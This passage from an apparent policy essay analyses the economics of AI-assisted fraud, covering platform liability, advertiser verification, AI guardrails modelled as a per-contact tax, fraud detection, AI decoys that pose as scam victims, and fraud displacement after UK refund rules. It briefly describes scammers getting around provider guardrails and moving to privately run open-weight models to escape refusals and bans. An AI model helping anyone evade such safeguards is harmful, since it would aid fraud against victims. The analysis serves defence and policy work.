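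A platform is liable under this rule only after somebody has reported a scam to it, so it has good reason to act on complaints but little reason to look for scams itself. Generative AI makes this problem worse because, if a scammer can produce a new advert in seconds, removing a reported one leaves many others, and the next victim may see one that nobody has reported yet.

Checking advertisers before they publish would avoid this delay. The same deal requires advertisers of financial services to show the largest platforms and search engines that they are legally allowed to offer those services. Investment scams made up about 41% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so a check limited to finance could still matter a great deal. The strength of the check depends on what the platform accepts as proof. Scammers can use AI to forge a licence, but not to add a name to a regulator's public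 register. They could still use a registered firm's name, so the platform would also need to confirm that the firm placed the advert.

### Guardrails as a tax on misuse

AI providers cannot stop every scammer, but they can make fraud take more time and money. Hughes and colleagues found that guardrails make AI harder to use for people on cybercrime forums, even when people can get around them, and they credit guardrails and saturation with holding back new AI-related harms. Guardrails have this effect partly because most forum members use ordinary commercial products instead of tools built for crime, so their requests pass through the providers' filters.

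The friction works like a tax on each contact:

**tax per contact = B / m**

B is what it costs the scammer to replace a banned account, including lost time, and m is the number of contacts made before the ban. If a replacement costs $20 and an account lasts for 1,000 contacts, the tax is 2 cents per contact, which removes $2,000 of the $4,500 that AI adds to the base campaign. If the provider bans accounts after 500 contacts instead, the tax doubles to 4 cents and removes $4,000.

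Open-weight models limit this tax because scammers can run them privately, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account. If, for example, moving to such a model raises the cost per contact from half a cent to 3 cents, bans can impose a tax of at most 2.5 cents, because scammers would switch before paying more. The German university test of phishing emails suggests that the limit is already low, since small open models wrote its personal emails for about 3 cents each. The limit should fall further if open models keep catching up with the leading ones as quickly as Boston Consulting Group's consultants estimate.

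Setting up a private model takes some skill and money, which is a heavier burden for small operators. If setup costs $2,000, a beginner who runs one campaign pays all of it for that campaign, while an organisation that runs 50 pays $40 for each. Guardrails therefore probably do more to keep newcomers out than to slow scam compounds. Consistent with this, the compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were still using ChatGPT daily. They routinely used it for translation, which a provider cannot refuse to everyone without turning away millions of honest customers.

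### Detection and decoys

Banks and telecoms firms can use the same technology for defence. Twelve of the 23 payment firms that supplied data to Frontier Economics had bought outside tools since 2023, mostly to learn customers' normal behaviour and flag payments that don't fit it. Firms also described using scoring software and monitoring incoming money more closely. Firms introduced these controls together, so the fall in losses can't be used to measure how much AI contributed.

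Detecting fraud by a message's wording seems unlikely to work well, given that the German university's spam filter missed nearly all the test emails. Checks on the sender are harder to defeat with better writing, and the new European rules encourage them by requiring telecoms and internet firms to detect faked caller numbers and sender addresses.

A more aggressive defence uses AI to pose as a victim, which scam-baiters have long done by hand to waste fraudsters' time. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) examines a company's system that wrote to 2,638 known scam email addresses over five months. ChatGPT drafted the messages, and a person approved each one. Nearly half of the scammers replied (48.7%), and about half of the addresses that didn't reply were already dead. Conversations that got going typically had nine messages and lasted just over four days. Scammers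 gave away payment details, such as the number of a mule account, in about 32% of the conversations in which they replied, or roughly 400 conversations.

Scammers wrote 632 characters a message, against 152 for the decoys, but the time they lost was worth little. If each of their 9,320 messages took two minutes to write, they spent about 311 hours. At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour used above, that is $1,700, or $1.32 a conversation. A scammer who uses AI to write replies would lose less.

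In Herley's terms, each decoy is a false positive that looks exactly like a victim. Suppose scammers meet q decoys for every real victim. Leaving other costs aside, answering them all pays only if:

**q < G / (C + A)**

G is the net gain from a victim, C is the cost of talking to a decoy, and A is the cost of the payment account that the scammer loses by revealing it. With G at $2,000 as before, and an invented $200 for the account, the scammer can tolerate this many decoys per victim:

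| Cost of a conversation | Decoy only wastes time | Decoy also gets an account closed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 9 |
| 20 cents | 10,000 | 10 |

When AI makes the scammer's side of the conversation a hundred times cheaper, decoys that only waste time become a hundred times less effective, but decoys that expose accounts remain nearly as effective. If only 32% of the decoys meant to expose accounts learn an account number, the limits in the last column rise to about 24 and 31, still far below 10,000. These decoys are therefore a promising defense against cheap AI conversation, provided that banks close the accounts quickly. The company in the study passed its findings to banks and the authorities.

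Decoys are difficult to run at a large enough scale. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues described above, scammers lost money only when AI agents made up more than half of the apparent victims, and a system in which a person approves every message cannot come near that share. Closing one account may not be enough either. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot pose as a customer to 53 sellers of illicit video chats on Telegram, a trade that criminals also use for blackmail. Thirty sellers carried on normally and revealed 62 payment details, about two each. Yao and colleagues argue that decoys would make such businesses less efficient and more costly, but they tested only whether the sellers would talk.

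### Where the fraud went

Scammers who find one route blocked may switch to another. British losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the refund rule does not cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics cannot say how much of this rise the rule caused, but most of the people it interviewed thought that scammers were, at least in part, changing their methods to get round the new controls.

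Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose by more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since early 2023, before the rule was final. Many banks also include them in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting them again would count much of the same money twice.

The yearly balance, if every extra pound sent abroad came from fraud that the rule displaced, looks like this:

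| Change | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams over Faster Payments | 73 |
| Probable fall in scams that victims have not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in scam payments abroad | −39 |
| Fraud prevented on balance | 52 |
| Extra costs to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to 8 |

On these figures, displacement undid at most about two-fifths of the fall, so the rule prevented fraud, but it saved roughly as much as it cost. The calculation leaves out victims' distress and customers' lost time, which the regulator had predicted would be worth £6 million to £25 million a year. It also assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Losses to the covered scams were about £350 million that year, so growth of only 5% a year would have added £36 million by 2025, more than even the highest estimate for lost time.

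The controls may also have pushed fraud into other parts of the banks' own business. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they had moved staff and money away from fighting other kinds of fraud to meet the new rule, while others said their investment had helped against all kinds. Unauthorised fraud, such as card theft, still cost £703 million in 2025, twice as much as the scams the rule targets.

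The evaluation counts British losses, so it would miss scammers who switched to victims in other countries. AI probably makes switching easier. Suppose the controls have cut a scammer's profit from British victims to the $7,350 calculated above, and that another country offers $8,000 before the cost of new scripts, websites and translators. If that cost is $2,000, the scammer earns more by staying. If AI cuts it to $500, the scammer earns $7,500 by moving, and the fraud continues abroad.

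Even then, the scammer makes less than the $10,500 that the British campaign made before the controls. The new profit is also below the $8,000 that the beginner in the earlier example needed to take up fraud. The same controls can therefore push most of an established scammer's business abroad and still keep some newcomers from starting.
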